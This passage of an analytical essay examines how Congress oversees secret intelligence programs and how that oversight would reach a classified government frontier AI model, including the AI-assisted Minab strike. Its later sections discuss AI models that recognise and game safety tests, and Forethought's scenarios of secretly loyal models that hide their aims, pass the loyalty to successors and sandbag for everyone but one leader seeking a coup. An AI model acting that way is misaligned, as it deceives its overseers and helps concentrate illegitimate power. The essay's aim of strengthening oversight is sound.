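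Johnson later developed this into what he calls a shock theory. Slick (2018) describes the cycle in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review of Johnson's book on the subject. A scandal breaks, Congress holds a short, well-publicised investigation, and members oversee the agencies energetically for a while. Then they drift to other priorities, which allows another scandal to develop. Sustained press coverage usually triggers the cycle. Snowden's disclosures fit the theory poorly, because months of front-page stories produced what Slick calls only a modest response from Congress. That judgement is a little harsh, since Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records two years later.

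The theory fits the table well, since most of the reforms in the table's last column followed a public exposure. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody can say beforehand how large a shock has to be to bring reform. Slick himself wonders whether Russian interference in the 2016 election was large enough.

Johnson also thinks personality matters, and Edward Boland is his best example. As the first chairman of the House committee, Boland tried to protect the agencies from aggressive questions. After clashing with William Casey over Nicaragua, he wrote the ban on funding the contras. Johnson counts Lee Hamilton among the dedicated overseers, but Hamilton still believed false denials about the contras. Johnson writes that later overseers learned to put suspects under oath and to check the rumours even after they had testified.

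### A bureaucracy that outlasts its masters

Zegart and Johnson assume that elected politicians could control the agencies if they tried harder. Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, doubts this. He borrows from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer who thought Britain's grand public institutions hid the ones that really governed. In Glennon's version, the officials who run the security agencies set American policy, while the public believes Congress, the courts and the president do. He calls judicial review "negligible" and presidential control "nominal".

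Glennon's main evidence is how little changed when Obama succeeded Bush. Obama had criticised Bush's counterterrorism policies throughout his campaign. In office he ended torture, but he continued every covert action program he inherited, ordered six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had, and threatened to veto a bill under which more legislators would have been told about covert action. Glennon reasons that if two such different presidents acted so similarly, something other than elections must be producing the policy.

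The theory helps explain why committee members, who come and go, struggle against officials who stay for decades. But it understates the president's role. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls the theory "only partly correct" and points out that the White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Church and Pike both concluded that the CIA mostly acted under presidential authority, and Bush approved the wiretapping.

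Events since 2025 make presidential control look even more real. *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, published by Executive Functions in December 2025, describes "unprecedented vertical control over the executive branch", achieved partly through loyalty tests and quick dismissals. If a president can purge a bureaucracy in a few months, that bureaucracy is not secretly in charge. Glennon may still be right that Congress and the courts are weak, since a president's control over the agencies does not give congressional committees any more information.

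### The case that oversight works

Jack Goldsmith, one of the Justice Department lawyers who forced changes to the wiretapping program in 2004, sees the same continuity between Bush and Obama but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The accountable presidency*, Goldsmith (2010) argues that by 2008 Congress, the courts or both had challenged, changed and then conditionally approved almost every part of Bush's early counterterrorism program, and that Obama kept the policies because they were no longer the ones that had caused the outrage.

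On this view, overseers can come second and still do their job. Reporters exposed the secret prisons and the wiretapping. Human rights lawyers took Guantanamo prisoners' cases to the Supreme Court and won. Inspectors general found out what had happened, and Congress wrote new rules. Harvard Law School's *A harmonious system of mutual frustration*, a profile of Goldsmith, adds that the secret prisons Obama ordered closed had been nearly empty for two years.

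Goldsmith's argument that oversight prevents abuses is stronger still. When he wrote, the CIA had well over a hundred lawyers and the Pentagon more than ten thousand, who spent their days asking what an inspector, a judge or a committee might later say. An official who knows he will have to report an operation may drop its worst parts before telling Congress. Presidents could once wiretap whomever they liked in the name of national security, but are now constrained by criminal laws and a court.

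There is good evidence that attention from Congress deters at least one kind of operation, covert attempts to change foreign governments. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, a 2024 study by Nedal and Schramm, compared the number of American attempts during the Cold War with how much attention legislators paid to covert action, measured using the Congressional Record, the published account of debates. More attention was associated with fewer attempts. Archives on particular operations, such as the one in Angola, showed that officials worried about the political damage and the greater risk of failure.

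These operations were most common in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to their lowest point in the mid-to-late 1970s, and surged again under Reagan. The steep fall began before the reforms of 1973 to 1975, so the reforms cannot have started it. Nedal and Schramm therefore credit congressional attention more than formal rules, and warn that attention can fade while the rules stay in place. Their findings are good evidence that Congress can restrain presidents, but weaker evidence that briefing eight leaders in private does, because they measured what legislators said on the record.

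Defenders also argue that presidents drop some covert actions after a committee objects, which would be oversight at its best because it prevents harm. Public examples are scarce because a cancelled operation normally stays classified. The closest well-documented cases are less clear-cut. Congress cut off the contras' money after the committees objected, but White House staff found other money. A congressional aide told Zegart that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years and that two eventually ended, but only after Congress had kept them funded "longer than they should have been". An article carried by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights says there is no evidence that the committees ever used their powers to stop or seriously change the CIA's failed program in Syria.

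Goldsmith's case has two serious weaknesses. First, the system he describes corrected the interrogation program only after nearly all of its victims had suffered under it. Second, senior officials escaped punishment for torture and for sending prisoners abroad for interrogation, which is why *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, a critique of his 2012 book, accuses him of "defining accountability down". Officials who expect no punishment have less reason to be careful next time, even if changing a policy matters more than punishing the people responsible for it, as Goldsmith could argue.

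The other weakness is that oversight depends on people breaking the rules by leaking, so it gets weaker when the government makes leaking more dangerous. Glennon notes that the Obama administration used the Espionage Act to prosecute leakers eight times in its first term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years.

Goldsmith has become less confident about the internal checks. In April 2025, according to Executive Functions' *In the Media*, he said the administration was sidelining the Justice Department office he once led so that the president could act "without any internal executive branch legal constraints". His assessment that December, written with Bob Bauer, was more mixed. Judges were still blocking many of Trump's actions, including several deployments of the National Guard. But those actions were public, so people could challenge them in court.

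### Successes nobody can see

The table cannot settle the argument between Goldsmith and the critics, because it includes only failures that became public. If the committees had quietly talked presidents out of thirty bad operations since 1976, the public would not know and the table would look the same. Zegart makes the same point about her own data. Intelligence officials talk about "the threat of the green felt table", meaning a future hearing, and when that threat works, outsiders see no sign of oversight.

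Some of the overseers' secret successes have become public, mostly by accident. The FISA court restricted the NSA's telephone searches in 2009 and ruled against its internet collection in 2011, but the public learned of both only after Snowden's leaks. Without those leaks, two of the overseers' best results would be missing from the table. Other successes probably remain secret, so the true share of problems first caught by standing overseers is probably higher than a quarter or a third.

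Secrecy also hides failures. Reporters, auditors and judges may have missed some abuses, and counting those would make both the delay and the overseers' record look worse. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as critics sometimes do, that the known scandals are the whole story, or to count each absence of scandal as a success, as defenders do.

Checking a sample of ordinary cases is a better way to judge oversight than waiting for exposures. The FISA court's published figures on changed and refused applications support the overseers, but the inspector general's review of 29 FBI applications after the Carter Page affair found errors, mostly minor, that the court had no way of spotting, which supports the critics. No comparable sample exists for covert action, where the committees' files remain closed and the dispute over deterrence matters most.

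## How classified government AI is supervised now

Congress wrote most of its rules for reporting secret work with particular operations in mind, such as arming rebels or sabotaging a factory. A frontier AI model can help with almost any operation, or with office work. The main reporting laws do not mention such models, so what an agency must tell Congress depends on who runs the model and what they use it for.

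### A secret model at the NSA

If the NSA secretly bought exclusive use of a new frontier model and trained it further on intercepted messages, the law would treat this as an intelligence activity, and the funding would be a line in a classified budget. It would almost certainly not be a covert action, because training a model does not influence events abroad, so the president would not need to sign a finding. If the CIA later used the model to run a hidden propaganda campaign in another country, the campaign would need a finding, but the finding might not mention the model. It might also omit the company that supplied the model, because government contractors are exempt from the rule that findings must disclose the role of outsiders.

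The NSA would have to keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, including significant ones it was still planning. But the law does not define "significant". NSA lawyers could describe the model as a software upgrade and report it only when analysts started using it for something new. They would probably report a purchase costing billions of dollars, if only because the committees would notice the spending. A cheaper model, adapted from one the company already sold, would be easier to leave unreported.

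The duty to report is clearest if the NSA creates a new compartment for the model. The agency would have to notify Congress in advance, and regular briefings would follow, so the extra secrecy inside the government would make the model harder to hide from Congress. But the NSA could instead put the model into an existing compartment, and the committees might then hear of it only if officials mentioned it at the next regular briefing.

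The committees would also see the model's cost, though it can be hard to find. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House committee complained in its 2027 bill that a "significant" amount of intelligence money does not appear in the documents agencies send to justify their budgets. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, and only one has earned a clean audit.

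The cost also reveals little about what a model can do. According to an article on Just Security, a national security law site, the committees usually track a program's cost, schedule and milestones. These measures work fairly well for a satellite, but an AI project may change its goals halfway through, and some failure is normal. The article adds that committees commonly assign staff by agency, often one person to each, so the person who covers the NSA might never see a similar model at the CIA.

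If the messages came from Section 702 surveillance, the FISA court's rules on keeping and using Americans' messages would also apply. Officials wrote those rules mainly for analysts who search and read messages, and it is not obvious how the rules apply to a model trained on millions of messages. In the dispute over filtering tools, the government decided for itself that a new technique was not a search. It might make the same decision about training a model, and the court might find out only later.

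### The same model in another department

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director normally also commands the military's cyber forces, so the same model could easily serve both. If the Pentagon ran the model under military authority, the defense committees would do most of the oversight. They would normally get 30 days' notice before the Pentagon started a special access program for it, though the secretary of defense could then limit many of the details to a few members. Without such a program, the model might appear only as a line in the Pentagon's classified budget.

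The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes "siloes between Title 10 and Title 50 special access programs that impede oversight". Title 10 covers the military, and Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence. The committee was writing about space programs, but the problem could be worse for AI, because officials could share a model between an intelligence program and a military one by creating new user accounts. An agency that moves a capability into a Pentagon special access program normally has to notify Congress, but lawyers could dispute whether sharing a model counts as moving it.

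The appropriators are better placed to see both military and intelligence programs. A single bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts at nearly $1.1 trillion, funds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. But the subcommittee that writes it has little time to examine any one program.

The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the government's largest supercomputers. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", which, as written, is broader than the NSA's duty to report significant plans. But several committees would share oversight of a model that helped design both reactors and warheads, and each might assume that another was watching it.

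Oversight is weakest at the Commerce Department. It tests companies' models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and controls exports, but it isn't an intelligence agency. If it kept a secret model of its own, it would have no standing duty to inform the intelligence committees. The committees that oversee Commerce could hold hearings and demand documents, but they would first have to suspect that the model existed.

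| Who runs the model | Closest legal category | Who in Congress should learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA or CIA | Intelligence activity, or a compartmented program if the agency creates one | Intelligence committees |
| Pentagon, under military authority | Special access program, or a classified budget line | Defense committees |
| Energy Department | Departmental activity under the old atomic energy duty | Energy committees; Armed Services for weapons work; intelligence committees if its intelligence office takes part |
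| Commerce Department | Mostly a budget line | Commerce and science committees; Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs for export controls |
| Any of them, for a covert action | Covert action | Intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight |

### Presidential rules on AI

In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework of rules for military and intelligence agencies. The framework banned a few uses, such as removing human control from a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in writing. Each agency also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact uses. Congress could have asked for those lists and used them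 to start looking for secret models.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and told officials to review what the government had done under the order. This left the memorandum's standing uncertain, and outsiders cannot easily tell which agencies still follow its framework.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system for reviewing companies' frontier models before release. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days of private negotiations.

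Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is now voluntary "in name only", because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank consistently criticizes the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It makes sense to keep some tests secret, since a company could train a model to pass tests it had seen, but that doesn't explain why the administration would hide who makes the decisions or how a company can appeal.

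The order would do little to help supervise the NSA's secret model because it covers what companies release to the public. An agency that trains a model for itself has no public release to review.

### AI in the 2027 intelligence bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 intelligence bill in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. A section by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would require the director of national intelligence to report any "novel use" of AI to the intelligence committees before agencies deploy it. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Kelly's office, says the reports would describe the risks and advantages of each use, along with plans for further testing.

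This section comes closest in the bill to requiring agencies to report a secret frontier model. It would require a report before NSA analysts used the model in a new way, but apparently not before the agency bought or trained it. Agencies would presumably decide what counts as novel, as they now decide what counts as significant. The section covers only the intelligence agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a model the Pentagon ran under military authority.

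Other sections of the bill would order a review of how the intelligence agencies use AI to choose targets to kill or destroy, and would require labels on AI outputs used in those decisions. The bill would also direct intelligence researchers to study how AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, but it would not fund a new overseer.

The House Intelligence Committee, which passed its bill in July, seems more interested in getting agencies to use AI. Its bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, though the amount is classified. It would also write the post of chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies into law. The Senate bill assigns work to this officer, but Federal News Network could not tell whether anyone holds the job. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026), chairman Rick Crawford promised rigorous oversight and a "particularly strong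 focus on the global AI race". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had trouble combining the same two aims.

Senators cannot always debate the secret parts of these bills. Ron Wyden wrote two amendments to the Senate bill's classified annex because he had "deep concerns" about certain intelligence activities. The annex contains a spending schedule with the force of law. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the Republican majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden says that he submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and that he could not recall a similar refusal in his more than 25 years on the committee. No public information connects these activities to AI, but a majority could block debate on a secret AI program in the same way.

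Wyden also objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those lawyers would advise on whether an AI program was significant or novel enough to report.

### What members of Congress have asked

Congress has received some of its information about frontier AI directly from the companies that build it. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings on their new hacking-capable models for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees. These briefings were useful because the companies know their own models best, but a company has an interest in how Congress sees its product and may not know what an agency does with a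 model on a classified network.

In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its treatment of frontier models. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they asked nine questions, including who decides that a model is dangerous, under what legal authority, and how a company can challenge the decision. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the five. He may have signed partly for the publicity, but the letter suggests that one of the best-informed members of Congress did not know the rules.

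In October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, requested a closed briefing by November 11 on AI at the White House (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 consulting Grok, xAI's chatbot, including about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They also raised the strike on a school in Iran and a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified.

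Much of Raskin and Garcia's letter concerned records. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers what Trump and his staff type into a chatbot and its replies. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI material they rely on for decisions, but leaves them to judge when that applies. If nobody keeps these exchanges, a later inquiry will have little evidence to examine.

It is unclear whether the administration answered either letter. The lawmakers who wrote them were all in the minority and could not compel a reply, but their party will control both chambers from January.

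### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guard compound in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 157, by a UN mission, to more than 175, by Iranian officials, and about 120 were children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible, though Trump said in June that he didn't think they were.

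American forces relied heavily on AI that day. They used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a target the software has detected, compare the weapons available nearby and order the strike. More than 1,000 targets were hit with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Anthropic's Claude was built into the system. In a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centers, the government also admitted using his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

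There is also good evidence that the military's information about the school was outdated. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the mistake to 2019, when an analyst noticed that a building listed as a naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the military's official target database, which dates from the 1980s, and nobody corrected the entry.

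People disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike. Officials who spoke to reporters in March blamed humans, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account that attributes the strike to outdated data and a very fast, software-supported process, but not to a language model. Later reports gave Maven a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) covers an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

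These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have processed a wrong entry as designed, and a person could still have approved the strike. The public doesn't know whether that person had time to check the entry, which matters more than who made the final decision. The military has an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

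The Pentagon itself may not know exactly what part AI played. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson discussing a different attack said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. The reported finding that Maven recommended the school suggests some records exist for Minab. The labels in the Senate's intelligence bill would make such records more common, at least for AI outputs from the intelligence agencies.

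Congress has repeatedly asked what happened. A group of 121 House members wrote to the Pentagon on March 12. A later letter, published by Representative Crow's office (2026), quotes the reply, which promised to share the results of an investigation once it was complete. On May 19 the head of Central Command, which runs the war, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings, and a Pentagon official answered that the investigation was ongoing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the investigation report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be withheld until after the November elections.

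By November 26, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not released the investigation's findings. Investigating so many deaths can reasonably take months, and parts of the findings may need to stay secret, but the senators had asked for an unclassified version, and Congress could also read a classified one.

Outsiders learned about the Minab strike in nearly all the ways that secrecy usually prevents. Reporters had satellite images and the school's archived website, Iran publicised the deaths, and American officials talked to the press. A failure in a secret AI program would probably produce much less evidence. Responsibility for overseeing the Minab case is also split among committees, because the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the target database, while Central Command, which the Armed Services Committees oversee, directed the strikes.

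Senators from both parties have tried to get the report by restricting funds. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes a provision in the Senate's 2027 defense bill that would limit Hegseth's office to a quarter of its travel budget until he submits the unredacted report. By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the bill and the full House had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The provision has no force until both chambers agree on a final bill and the president signs it. From January, the new Democratic chairs could subpoena the report without waiting for a new law.

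## Would the same design work for a state-held frontier AI program?

Senators could threaten Hegseth's travel budget because they knew that the Minab strike had happened and that a report on it existed. Congress would first have to learn that a secret AI program existed. How hard that would be depends mostly on whether the government trained its own model or adapted someone else's.

A government would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch without anyone noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI research group Forethought, cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The data centres could cost hundreds of billions. They also need land, chips and a lot of electricity, so suppliers, power companies and local officials would know that somebody was building something large. They might not know what it was for,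 and Congress might not learn that from the budget either. A billion dollars is about 0.1% of the bill that funds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and in 1944 officials hid $800 million for the atomic bomb under a single heading.

Adapting an existing model leaves far fewer traces. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent, freely downloadable models were about as good at hacking as companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier (*Updates on AISI's work*). An agency could download such a model and train it further on secret files, using computers it already had. Its model would lag the frontier by some months, unless a company handed over a copy of its newest one. Staff at that company would know about the handover but perhaps little else, because government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data on how officials use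 a model, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

So Congress would probably notice a huge program and could easily miss a small one, and the small one might be nearly as capable.

### Six-monthly briefings and eight months of progress

A committee that knows about a program also has to keep up with it. Under existing rules, the twice-yearly briefings on compartmented programs and the 180-day review of covert actions known only to the Gang of Eight set a minimum pace. The AI Security Institute's published tests show roughly how much a model's abilities could change in those six months.

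Suppose a secret program had the same models that companies developed in 2026, and officials briefed Congress on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed the 32-step attack, which would take a person about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. The institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, so an honest briefing that spring would have described a model that sometimes succeeded against weakly defended ones.

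On December 1 the AI Security Institute published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

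| Date in 2026 | Reporting duty | Public evidence on AI hacking |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | First briefing | Mythos Preview announced; it sometimes beats a weak network |
| By early May | None | GPT-5.5 reaches a similar level |
| September 28 | None | Institute publishes a different test of GPT-6 Astra |
| October 4 | 180-day review | Zero Energy results not yet published |
| October 7 | Second briefing | Zero Energy results not yet published |
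| December 1 | None until April 2027 | Both Astra models beat a hardened network |

GPT-6 Astra existed before the October briefing, but nobody outside the program had published evidence that it could break into a hardened network. If the program's own staff had not tested for this, they could have briefed Congress honestly in October and still left out the most important fact about their model. Members would have waited until April for the next routine briefing. More frequent briefings would shorten the wait but would not require anyone to run the test.

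The institute's estimates of the general trend support this. It measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes its February 2026 estimate that the length of task models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.4 between six-monthly briefings, compared with about 1.7 under the institute's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months. Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute's specialists had expected Zero Energy to hold up "for a lot longer" than it did.

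These tests were limited because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders limits what the results show about any attacker, but the disabled safeguards are less of a concern here because an agency with its own copy of a model would probably remove many of them anyway.

The timetable is also less rigid than it appears in the table. The 180-day review applies only to covert actions, so possessing a model would not trigger it. A committee can ask for a briefing on a compartmented program at any time, and agencies must report significant plans without being asked. But members need a reason to ask. The public got one in 2026, when OpenAI announced before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the model having a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition,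 a model at that level might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The managers of a secret program would have no customers to warn, and so less reason to make such an announcement.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the difficulty of understanding such a program a "double black box", a term she explained in a podcast interview about her book of that name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025, *The Double Black Box*). The outer box is official secrecy, which hides a program from the public and most officials. The inner box is the AI system. Engineers can see a neural network's inputs and outputs, but they often can't tell why it produced a particular answer.

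Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, raised the objection that a committee can get past the secrecy by summoning an official, but it still won't learn why the system chose a target if the official doesn't know. Deeks agreed that Congress probably can't solve this problem directly, but she thinks it can help indirectly. If members always ask for the system's explanation, agencies have a reason to buy systems that give one. Congress can also cut off funding for a system until it makes fewer mistakes. She warned, however, that a system may make up a plausible explanation.

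People do that as well, as Rozenshtein pointed out. Deeks replied that legislators can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the truth starts to emerge. An overseer with access to a model could in some ways do better by running the same case hundreds of times and changing one fact each time. However, the current reporting rules entitle Congress to briefings and documents, not access to the model.

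Test results can mislead members too, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested and occasionally behave differently as a result. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

Unexpectedly, models can do worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its score a lot. The better results in real use are mildly reassuring about those six models, but a committee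 told that a model "passed" would need to ask what the model had been told or could infer about the test's purpose.

A statement that a system follows the law can hide many decisions. Deeks described an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to detect speeding from the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets. If programmers can disagree this much about a speed limit, members learn very little from a briefing that a targeting system "complies with the laws of war."

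The reporting laws also assume separate, identifiable actions, such as a raid or a covert operation, as Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. An AI system that supports commanders may instead run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of the system's thousands of outputs it wanted to hear about. Patel also doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge this material if they get it.

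There is reason for optimism because overseers often don't need to understand how a machine works internally. Judge Bates, who was not an engineer, relied on a sample of messages to rule against the NSA in 2011. An overseer could likewise sample an AI system's outputs and count the mistakes. This should work for errors that happen regularly, but it would not work for something the system did only once, on one person's order.

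### How AI could help one person seize power

The Forethought report addresses that rare case. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which is well beyond what models could do in April 2025. In hacking, at least, models have moved quickly toward that level since then.

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people might refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few mature democracies have had one, largely because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader needs fewer people willing to cooperate.

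Forethought describes three ways this could become dangerous. The simplest is to make AI systems openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without a plot, because a president lawfully commands the armed forces and can reasonably ask military systems to obey him. Engineers might train the systems to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, perhaps because war was close and there was no time to debate it. The systems might then obey an illegal order.

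AI systems could also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to follow their stated rules. Researchers have already trained models to hide their true aims. Building a secret loyalty into a major model would currently take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. But once AI systems do most AI research, the head of a project could have them do this work. A secretly loyal model could then pass the loyalty to the next generation while helping to build it, and a later model might end up running weapons for a military whose careful tests had missed the loyalty.

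Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs may leave only a handful of projects able to compete, and a government might merge those into one. Within a project, managers might withhold the most dangerous abilities from ordinary staff for good security reasons, while keeping access themselves. They could use these systems to hack military equipment, design weapons, or plan a slower takeover through elections and the courts.

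These dangers reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access can insert loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find. A secretly loyal system can in turn do poor work for everyone except its master, so that only the master can use its real abilities.

A plotter might not need to control most of the armed forces. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, draws on a study of military coups to explain that officers want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when enough of them believe it has already won. He thinks a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

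Delegated oversight would catch open loyalty to a leader and exclusive access more easily than secret loyalty. Committee staff could look for open loyalty by reading the rules that engineers train a model to follow, and for exclusive access by reading the list of users. Neither takes much technical skill. Because no document would mention a secret loyalty, Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's internal workings, its training data, and ideally the code that produced the model. It accepts that they might still miss one.

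### Fewer insiders

Much of the coup argument depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and people disagree about when it will. The loss of human staff could matter much sooner. In South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several military commanders refused orders that AI systems trained simply to obey would have followed. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse.

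American oversight has depended on similar people, mostly in less dramatic ways. Christopher Pyle, the Justice Department lawyers of 2004 and Edward Snowden all objected to programs they had learned about as insiders. Standing overseers have rarely been the first to discover a hidden program, so reducing the number of insiders also weakens the committees that depend on them.

Compartments already limit how many people witness a classified program, and automation would reduce that number further, even without a coup or a superhuman machine. Suppose an agency once needed 500 analysts to read intercepted messages and now needs 20 to supervise a model that reads them. Ninety-six percent of the people who might have objected are gone, and the agency can choose the remaining 20 for their discretion.

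AI systems that replace human staff could in principle also take over their role in reporting abuses. Forethought suggests building them to refuse illegal orders and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. If this worked, it could be better than relying on human conscience, since every copy of the model would report and the threat of prison would deter none of them. But the people who run a program, whom the models would need to report, also control how those models are trained. A committee that wanted this safeguard would need to make sure that nobody had removed it, and would probably have to tolerate many false reports.

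### Depending on the program, or fearing it

Overseers also have to be independent of the program they judge. Members of Congress are independent in one respect, because no agency can dismiss them. The Democratic majorities arriving in January also have political reasons to scrutinize a Republican administration.

Forethought argues that if one project were far ahead of everyone else, outsiders could not check its systems for secret loyalties because they would know much less than the project about how to create or detect such loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. As long as several companies have comparable models, overseers can use one company's model to examine another's.

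Fear could also weaken legislative oversight, though its effect is hard to measure. Members of Congress were afraid of what J. Edgar Hoover's FBI knew about them, and the CIA searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate it. An AI program that could break into networks and read millions of messages would make both kinds of spying easier. Even if its managers never used it this way, a senator with something to hide might hesitate to antagonize them.

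Legislators' enthusiasm for a program may be a more common problem than fear of the agency running it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy rarely feared the Atomic Energy Commission, but it wanted more reactors and bombs. Members of both parties now see AI as central to competition with China, and Deeks accepts that Congress may choose not to act if China seems to be pulling ahead. She hopes that allies will be more cautious. Partners who share intelligence or weapons with the United States can ask how its systems work and withhold cooperation if they dislike the answer.

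### Stopping a program that is already running

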